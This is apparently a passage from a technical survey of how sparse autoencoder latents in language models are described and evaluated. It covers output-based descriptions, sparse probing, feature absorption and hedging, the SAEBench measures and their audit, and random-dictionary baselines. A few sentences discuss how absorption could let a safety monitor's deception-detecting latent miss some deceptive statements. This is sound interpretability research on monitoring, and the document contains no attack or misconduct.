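Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two low-compute ways to describe a latent by its effect on the model's output. VocabProj converts the latent's decoder direction into a logit for each token, and a language model writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange strengthens the latent while the model under study processes 32 short random texts, and uses the tokens whose logits change most.

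They compared these with descriptions based on the strongest firings, using SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models, as well as individual neurons. Two tests measured different kinds of fit:

- **Input:** a language model writes five sentences that should activate the latent according to its description and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate it more on average.
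- **Output:** a judge sees three sets of text, each written by the model while a different latent was strengthened. The description passes if the judge matches it to the right set, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on when a latent fires did better on the input test, and those based on its effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. For example, one latent fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war. Together these suggest "trade war" or "bidding war", which neither description would convey alone.

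The tests are fairly lenient. The input test doesn't check whether the description covers the latent's firings in real text, so a description of "buffers" could pass even if the latent fired mostly on "Buffy". Detection over the full range of firings would be more likely to catch this. The output test artificially strengthens a latent, which may produce effects that the latent doesn't have at its normal values.

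VocabProj also skips every layer between the SAE and the output, so its results don't reflect what those layers do with the direction. It worked less well in early layers. Both methods depend on lists of tokens, so they are poorly suited to latents for things like position in a text.

A latent's effects can suggest what activates it, even when it seems dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, listed as dead. They generated test prompts from the two methods' tokens and descriptions, and activated 62% of the residual-stream latents. In most successful cases, the prompt was just the start-of-text token and one other token. This shows that the latents can fire, but such short prompts give little evidence of what they do in normal text.

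### Descriptions from the decoder direction alone

A newer approach inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model as if it were one of the model's own activations, and asks the model to describe it. It needs no example passages or list of tokens.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with a tool Anthropic built for another purpose. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards text that preserves enough information to reconstruct the activation.

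Lin and Chanin gave the verbalizer decoder directions from an SAE on Gemma 3 27B, and some of the resulting descriptions matched the passages on which the latents fired most strongly. The method could be cheaper than asking a frontier model, and it doesn't require choosing which passages to show or how to word the request. But they give no success rate, call the experiment very unscientific and don't know why the method works.

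They also warn that verbalizers can confabulate, or plausibly describe something that isn't there. This is a particular risk here because the verbalizer receives a single direction instead of a normal activation.

The reconstructor could in principle check for this by turning a description back into a vector and comparing that vector with the latent's direction, but the scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin suspect a mistake in how they set up the comparison. Measuring how similar the verbalizer's text was to an ordinary description of the same latent worked better, but this measures only whether the two descriptions agree, and both could be wrong.

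*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe decoder directions, using Neuronpedia's descriptions as the correct answers. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, gave descriptions that matched Neuronpedia's for 52% of latents it hadn't seen in training, compared with under 2% for the same model without this training. With 12,000 training examples, the match rate fell from 48% at a quarter of the model's depth to 25% at about 85% of its depth, so the method may work poorly at the later layers that many SAE studies use.

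A new description can differ from Neuronpedia's without being worse. Neuronpedia described one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model described it as "forever". The latent always fired most strongly on the word "forever" in the passages that Meng and colleagues inspected.

A model that is given only the decoder direction would write the same description for two latents that share a direction but never fire together, as in the proof by Suvorikova and colleagues. All methods of this kind have this limitation, and better training can't remove it. Only a test on real passages could tell the two latents apart.

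## Whether a latent matches a known concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as toxicity or French, can collect text labelled for it and look for a latent that fires on the positive examples and on little else, without needing a description of every latent. Because the labels exist before anyone looks at the SAE, this test can expose cases that the latent misses, which descriptions written from the latent's own firings tend to hide.

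### Sparse probing

The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which weights each coordinate and converts the sum into a probability. A plain probe on Llama 3.1 8B uses all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while a k-sparse probe on an SAE uses only k latents. A good score at k = 1 therefore means that a single latent captures most of the concept.

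Researchers commonly pick the k latents in one of two ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) takes those whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains a probe on all the latents, with an L1 penalty on its weights, then keeps the k latents with the largest weights.

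Precision and recall measure how well a latent matches a concept, such as "starts with L", on a set of labelled tokens. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur on tokens starting with L, and recall is the share of tokens starting with L on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
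|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, for lowercase "l" | 70 | 5 | 93% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Either that latent or one for capital "L" | 95 | 8 | 92% | 95% | 0.94 |

The numbers are invented, but Chanin and colleagues found such a pair of latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They count a concept as split between latents if adding another latent to the probe raises F1 by more than 0.03. This kind of splitting does little harm here because both latents are easy to find and interpret.

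A latent can pass an F1 threshold even if it misses most of a concept's tokens. *Tree SAE* (2026), which reuses the first-letter test, counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. A latent that misses 70% of the tokens starting with that letter would pass if 70% of its firings were correct.

### Absorption

A word's first letter makes a good test because the correct answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short lists of words with their first letters, leaving the model to supply the letter for the last word. They examined the activation at that word. For each letter, they compared a plain probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

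No SAE matched the plain probe. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision but low recall, and those with a high L0 had the opposite problem. On average, F1 was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best value varied by letter.

In some of the missed cases, a more specific latent fired instead. One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, which fired on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, did. Its decoder direction had a component along the probe's "starts with S" direction that was only about a fifth as large as the first latent's. But this latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added about the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

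The model was using the part of the "short" latent's direction that lay along the probe. Setting this latent to zero damaged the model's answer far more than setting any other latent to zero, but the effect almost disappeared when the researchers first removed that part. They call this absorption because the specific latent has taken over part of the general latent's function.

Absorption lowers the training loss. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", and suppose that the two are perpendicular and each has strength 1. "Snake" then has the activation s, and "short" has s + t. Both of the following SAEs reconstruct the two words perfectly:

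| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on "snake" | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No absorption** | | | | |
| S latent | s | s | 1 | 1 |
| "Short" latent | t | t | 0 | 1 |
| **Absorption** | | | | |
| S latent | s − t | s | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent | t | s + t | 0 | 1 |

Absorption reduces the number of active latents needed for "short" from two to one, and their total value from 2 to 1. An L1 penalty therefore favours the SAE with absorption, even though its latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short".

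The appendix of *A is for Absorption* also proves this for every intermediate degree of absorption. The proof allows the decoder direction s + t to be longer than 1, which many training methods don't allow. If the penalty takes length into account, the penalty for "short" is √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than 2.

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees one of their k places for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE on artificial data. They also found partial absorption when the general feature's strength varied. The general feature's latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at about a fifth of its normal value. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

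To measure how common absorption is, the team looked for words that the plain probe classified correctly but for which none of the latents for that letter activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if removing one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction had a component along the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

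The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and every SAE tested showed some absorption. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer. All the language models in the study have fewer than 3 billion parameters, but the argument does not depend on model size.

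First letters are an unusually simple concept, and the same failure could matter much more for a safety monitor. A latent that fires on most deceptive statements might miss one common kind because a narrower latent fires on it instead. Reading only the passages where the general latent fires would not reveal the gap.

### Hedging

Absorption requires enough latents to represent both the general feature and the specific one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how, when there are too few, a latent mixes in part of a related feature that has no latent of its own.

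The simplest case is an SAE with one latent and no biases. Suppose that a general feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with a specific feature on another 10%, and that their directions are perpendicular. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the reconstruction misses only the specific feature, and the expected squared error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the specific feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the 30% and much better on the 10%, so the error falls to 0.07 even though the latent now points in the wrong direction. This mixing happens because the dictionary has too few latents, but an L0 that is too low can cause similar mixing, as shown earlier.

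In experiments with two artificial features, the latent also included a negative amount of the second feature if the two rarely occurred together. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only when the features were positively correlated without one implying the other. In the other cases, mixing didn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty didn't discourage it.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, then training it further alongside a copy without the added latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was severe in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents and decreased with width, but was still present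 at 65,536.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging, because their inner dictionaries have to reconstruct the activation with few latents. Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions in much the same way. In the absorption example, the general latent's encoder direction changes while its decoder direction stays correct, so a mismatch between the two directions can be a sign of absorption.

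### SAEBench's eight measures

The usual plots of reconstruction error against L0 show neither problem. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put together eight measures to give a fuller picture:

- Loss recovered and automated interpretability are the scores for reconstructions and for written descriptions explained in earlier sections.
- Sparse probing measures how well one, two or five latents detect a labelled concept.
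- Feature absorption extends the first-letter test to all layers and to partial absorption.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies partly on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession, and measures how much of this reliance disappears when a few latents are set to zero.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the latents for one class, such as one profession, harms the classifier for that class but not those for other classes.
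- RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.
- Unlearning measures whether suppressing certain latents removes hazardous knowledge of biology while preserving other knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs did best at typical values of L0 on five of the eight measures (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), although they reconstructed activations less accurately.

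### The audit of SAEBench

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later audited five of these measures, along with a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The audit did not cover loss recovered, absorption or unlearning.

The first check was to run each measure five times on the same SAE, using a different random seed each time. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the standard deviation as a percentage of that average. The Gemma SAE has about 65,000 latents and the Llama SAE about 32,000.

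| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 (0.2%) | 0.742 (0.4%) |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 (1.2%) | 0.782 (0.4%) |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 (0.5%) | 0.860 (0.4%) |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 (4.4%) | 0.121 (4.6%) |
| TPP, removing 10 latents | 0.025 (39%) | 0.017 (18%) |
| TPP, removing 500 latents | 0.345 (2.8%) | 0.127 (2.9%) |

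The Llama SAE scores only 0.017 on TPP with 10 latents. By Chanin's formula, two SAEs like it would have to differ by about 0.012 before a single run of each could distinguish them.

Averaging over more runs reduces noise but can't fix a measure that tracks the wrong thing, so Chanin also followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma 2 2B. When 500 latents were removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. If these scores tracked quality, that would mean training makes an SAE worse. With the standard 10 latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. This check assumes that latents improve throughout training, which is plausible but can't be confirmed in a real language model.

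Artificial data avoids that assumption. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on activations built from 16,384 known features, and compared their scores on sparse probing, SCR and TPP with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones. Automated interpretability and RAVEL can't be checked this way, because they need real text or a real language model. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure puts the SAEs in the correct order and 0 means that its order is unrelated to the correct one:

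| Measure | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature with 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Probing for a single feature with 4 latents | 0.76 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.65 |
| SCR, removing 500 latents | −0.64 |
| TPP, removing 10 latents | −0.03 |
| TPP, removing 500 latents | 0.60 |

Despite its 0.65, SCR gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP with 500 latents is no more reliable, because its correlation rose to 0.71 when the test used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned. Chanin recommends using neither measure. Excluding them removes two of the five results in favour of Matryoshka SAEs, but the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data doesn't depend on either measure.

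Probing performed best, but it has limits. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, though their true quality varied widely. Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma 2 2B SAE so that each latent had the wrong one. The 113-dataset score stayed at 0.881, because a probe uses only the latents' values. A good probing score is therefore no evidence that a latent's decoder direction is correct, or that steering with it will work. The baseline score is also high, since an SAE with random directions and the same L0 reached 0.745.

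Small differences between SAEs remain hard to detect. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAE designs with three random seeds each and computed 34 scores for them. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. Two of the other three came from probing on 113 datasets. When probing used the original five datasets and one latent, a different design scored best for each seed.

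### SAE probes against plain probes

The 113 datasets come from Kantamneni and colleagues, who used them to compare SAE probes with ordinary ones. Each dataset is a yes-or-no task, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers ran the main experiments with Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones with Llama Scope on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B.

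Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents and were compared with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers applied to the raw activations.

To avoid picking winners after seeing the test results, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method for each task that did best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the candidate methods improved scores on new test data. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score.

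On average, SAE probes gave no benefit when there were few examples, very unequal classes or wrong labels. The results on Llama 3.1 8B were the same. SAE probes should have helped more in these conditions, because a few meaningful latents give a classifier less room to fit noise than thousands of coordinates do.

On Gemma 2 9B, SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", would have been more accurate if it had specified English.

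A latent can also score highly by detecting some other property that correlates with the labels. One latent reached an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about the topics of news articles. Its description was about mathematical and programming notation, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the texts by length. Choosing labels in advance guards against an overly generous description of a latent, but it doesn't rule out such correlations in the dataset.

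Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's main experiments used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values on 60 datasets, the SAE probe won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But that share fell to 8.7% when they also let the plain probe learn which tokens to use, so most of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE more of the text.

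In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on detecting harmful intent and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Chanin cites these results, which come from a safety-relevant task, as consistent with Kantamneni's findings. The DeepMind and Kantamneni results aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

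The toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* worked well without a trained classifier. A tenth of the labelled examples was enough to keep about 99% of its performance across 13 languages. Latents chosen on English text also worked well on Russian and French, though less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't report a plain probe's performance on the same data, so its results show that a few latents can be good enough for this task and easy to inspect, but not that they are better than the simpler probe.

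### Are SAEs better at finding unknown concepts?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but argue that they test SAEs on the wrong use. Each test starts with a chosen concept and uses the SAE to detect it, steer with it or remove it. They argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. A plain probe can't find such concepts because it needs labels for a particular concept.

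A plain probe on the activations should detect a concept better than a probe on SAE latents, because the latents are computed from the activations, lose some of their information and can't add any. This doesn't explain why SAE probes failed to help when training examples were scarce, since discarding irrelevant information should be useful in that setting. The latents may not have been good enough to provide that benefit because of hedging and absorption.

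The evidence that SAEs help discover unknown concepts is weaker than the evidence that they do poorly at detecting known ones. Peng and colleagues rely on two main examples of discovery. In the first, Movva and others found concepts that predict clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. In the second, Anthropic studied how a language model plans a poem or adds numbers. The Anthropic study used transcoders, which predict the output of a later part of the model instead of reconstructing the same activation, so it is only indirect evidence for the SAEs discussed here.

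Kantamneni and colleagues offer a more direct test, because they used SAE latents to discover problems in two datasets. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found sentences such as "He will can go" wrongly labelled as grammatical. In another, they found that text written by ChatGPT was more likely to end in a full stop than text written by people. They later found that they could have discovered both problems with a plain logistic regression.

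This weakens the claim that discovery *requires* an SAE, but it doesn't settle which method is more useful. The researchers found both problems with the SAE first, so they knew what to look for when they went back to the plain probe. The grammar latent was also better than the plain probe at judging the sentences that the dataset had mislabelled. Both tasks came with labels. A fair test would give the same data, with unknown problems, to two groups of researchers, one with an SAE and one without, and compare what each group found and how long it took.

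Some of the faults that make latents poor detectors matter less when latents are used for discovery. If a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label new headlines for protests directly and check, so it hardly matters that the latent missed some of them. The check has to use new data because some latents will appear related to clicks by chance. If none of 65,536 latents had any real connection to clicks, about 66 would still pass a significance threshold of one in a thousand.

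Failing to find a latent that matches a concept is much weaker evidence than finding one. If no latent in an SAE seems to represent deception, the model may still represent it. The SAE may have too few latents, the concept may be spread over several of them, or latents for more specific concepts may have absorbed it. An auditor who needs to rule a concept out should therefore also train a plain probe on labelled examples, though a failed probe wouldn't be conclusive either.

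## Comparison with random models and random dictionaries

A detection score of 0.83 or a probing accuracy of 0.72 is hard to interpret unless we know what a meaningless dictionary would score on the same test. To find out, researchers run a null test, in which they replace part of the system with random numbers, destroying anything that part had learned, and repeat the evaluation. If the score hardly changes, it can't be evidence of what that part had learned.

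Suppose guessing scores 0.50 on some test, a random dictionary 0.77 and a trained one 0.80. Only a tenth of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing comes from training. The trained dictionary may still be far better than the random one in ways the test doesn't measure.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 64 and a k of 32, and most trained on 100 million tokens. The team compared five versions of each model:

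- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never has the same vector twice.

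The Pythia-6.9B comparison used SAEs trained on every fourth layer, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar between the two. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models.

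A random transformer can give interpretable latents because its input text already has a sparse structure. Write a token's vector as x = Dz, where z lists the few properties present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find the properties. A rare word like "serendipitous" could get its own latent even in an untrained model. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to make their input sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more.

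Latents in the trained and random models did differ in how many distinct tokens they responded to. The measure was entropy, which is zero if all of a latent's activation falls on one token and rises as the activation spreads over more. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models. It tended to stay lower in the random models, where latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A latent that detects one word can have as high a fuzzing score as one that detects an abstract topic. Entropy doesn't measure abstraction either, since it was also high for the noise control.

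The result may also depend on the subject matter. Karvonen and others had found that SAEs extracted much more chess structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap's team suggests that meaningful concepts in language are usually rare, which makes them easy for an SAE to find, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions alongside each ordinary SAE:

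- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, 500 million training tokens and an L0 of 160. The table gives the BatchTopK scores. "Causal editing" is the RAVEL test of whether one fact can be changed without changing others.

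| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on written descriptions, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

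The paper's main claim is that its baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline comes this close on all three tests. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the causal editing score from the soft-frozen decoder.

The results for Llama 3 8B are more relevant to models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, but they don't include an interpretability score:

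| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The causal editing scores can't show whether the baselines are as good as a trained SAE on Llama. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect should get about 0.5. The trained SAE does barely better, at 0.533. One JumpReLU baseline on this layer failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, and still scored 0.485.

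Measuring from 0.5 also changes the comparison on Gemma. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5 and the SAE with a frozen decoder only 0.05 above it, so freezing the decoder removes about three quarters of the editing ability, while the soft-frozen SAE keeps all of it.

The probing results also don't fully support the claim that the baselines match trained SAEs. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons, across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality because each SAE had only three training runs.

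### How random the frozen dictionaries are

A decoder direction at the limit of the soft-frozen constraint has the form

d = 0.8 s + 0.6 u

where s is the random start and u is a direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose u. If u points along one of the model's features, the latent's cosine similarity to that feature is 0.6. Among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal about the model's features.

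Korznikov and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder can't learn a feature if its decoder directions must stay close to their random starting values, because the chance that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that no latent can point exactly along the feature, but a latent could still move partway towards it.

Their tests with tighter limits suggest that partial movement of the decoder matters. At a limit of 0.95, where the learned component can reach a length of only 0.31, the editing score was 0.681, compared with 0.562 for a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of start. Allowing this small movement closed about three quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE, although scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs.

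The completely frozen decoder has a different limitation as a null test. Descriptions and probes depend only on when a latent fires, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was trained normally. It's unsurprising, then, that probing results held up, as they did when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a finished SAE. The frozen decoder in the tables also wasn't fully random, because the researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. On Gemma, this raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570.

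Each control therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "SAEs do no better than random":

| Control | What SAE training can still change | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | when each latent fires | the test doesn't require learned decoder directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | when each latent fires, and part of its decoder direction | the test tolerates inaccurate decoder directions |
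| Frozen encoder | thresholds and decoder directions | the test doesn't require learned encoder directions |
| Random language model | the whole SAE | the test doesn't require anything the language model learned |

The paper also proposes an explanation, lazy training, in which SAEs may get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. But the measurements cover only the first tenth of training, and directions can move much further in other SAEs. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same layer for only 12 million tokens. Without a constraint, the median cosine similarity between the decoder directions' initial and final values was 0.231.

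Korznikov's team describes the work as a critique of evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs", which is a fair reading of the evidence. Clearly beating all three baselines is a useful minimum test for a new SAE, but an SAE that fails it may still have learned real features.

### Tests that separate trained from random dictionaries

Noël's comparison, also on Gemma 2 2B, is the closest thing to a published reply. Noël removed single latents and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, relative to the size of the change in the activation. Latents from a trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of latents from an untrained dictionary. The ratio against soft-frozen SAEs was 1.11 at a limit of 0.8, which could be chance, and 1.36 at 0.9. Noël concludes that most of the advantage comes from the trained encoder. The remaining advantage depends on how tightly the baseline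 constrains its decoder.

The clearest result in the 7–13B range comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They used a released SAE with 131,072 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to match items across formal systems, such as the same theorem written for the proof assistants Lean 4 and HOL Light. They ranked candidates by the similarity of their active latents, giving rare latents more weight. As a baseline, they built an encoder from 131,072 random directions and set its threshold so that about as many latents fired per token as in the SAE.

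A score of 1 means the correct theorem always ranked first. The trained SAE scored 0.898, the raw activations 0.539 and the random dictionary 0.349. The trained SAE scored significantly higher than the random dictionary in 16 of 17 such comparisons across the main tasks, so its latents carry information that sparsity alone doesn't provide.

This advantage depends on the weighting. Without it, the trained SAE scored 0.493 on the same task and the random dictionary 0.484, and the random dictionary did better at matching terms across languages. Common latents apparently mask the informative ones. The random dictionary is also a weaker baseline than Korznikov's, because nothing in it is trained. Its latents also fired less evenly, and 11% of them never fired on the sample used to set the threshold.

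Shi and colleagues cite an earlier test by Makelov and others, in which a model had to work out who receives something in a sentence. Editing a few latents controlled the model's answer much less well with a frozen decoder than with a trained one. This is consistent with the large drop in causal editing performance with the frozen decoder on Gemma.

Even setting random baselines aside, probing is a poor way to show the value of SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary directly from Gemma 3 4B's unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into logits. The dictionary needs no text or training, but it kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's above-chance probing accuracy. It is a much less compute-intensive alternative to an SAE rather than a null test, because the language model learned the matrix.

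### Synthetic data with known features

Random baselines help show which scores to distrust, but testing whether a trained SAE has found the right features requires data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

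When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four variants explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

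So an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong latents, even with ideal settings. The recovery rates probably don't carry over to an 8B model, because 3,200 features overlap heavily in 100 dimensions. If 20 features of strength 1 are active, the dot product of the activation with an inactive feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then exceed 1, the average value for an active one. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features out of 131,072, the standard deviation would be 0.16, and inactive features would exceed 1 extremely rarely.

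TopK's success shows that the features could be found, but its advantage may be specific to this kind of data. On Gemma 2 2B, the baselines came close to trained TopK SAEs too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* is more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some features tend to occur together, and a specific feature can occur only when the corresponding general feature does. They estimate that its features are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best SAE latents detected their features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. SAEs can therefore perform worse than probes even when every feature is a direction by construction.

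The benchmark can also reveal failures that would look like progress on a real model, where the true features are unknown. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the features became more crowded, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails under such favourable assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the artificial data is no harder than real activations, which nobody can check because the number of features, their correlations and their crowding are all guesses. An SAE that succeeds on the artificial data may still fail on a real model, where features may not be single directions and may have structure that nobody has thought to include.

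The ranking of SAE variants can change with the set-up. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which didn't include plain TopK, Matryoshka latents matched the features best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four variants on the same benchmark but measured the match differently, Matryoshka came last and TopK first.

A dictionary that fails to recover the features exactly can still be much better than a random one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started a slower dictionary-learning algorithm from a trained TopK decoder on synthetic data. The initial match to the true features was 0.87, compared with 0.30 from a random start. The random start needed about 50 rounds of learning to catch up.

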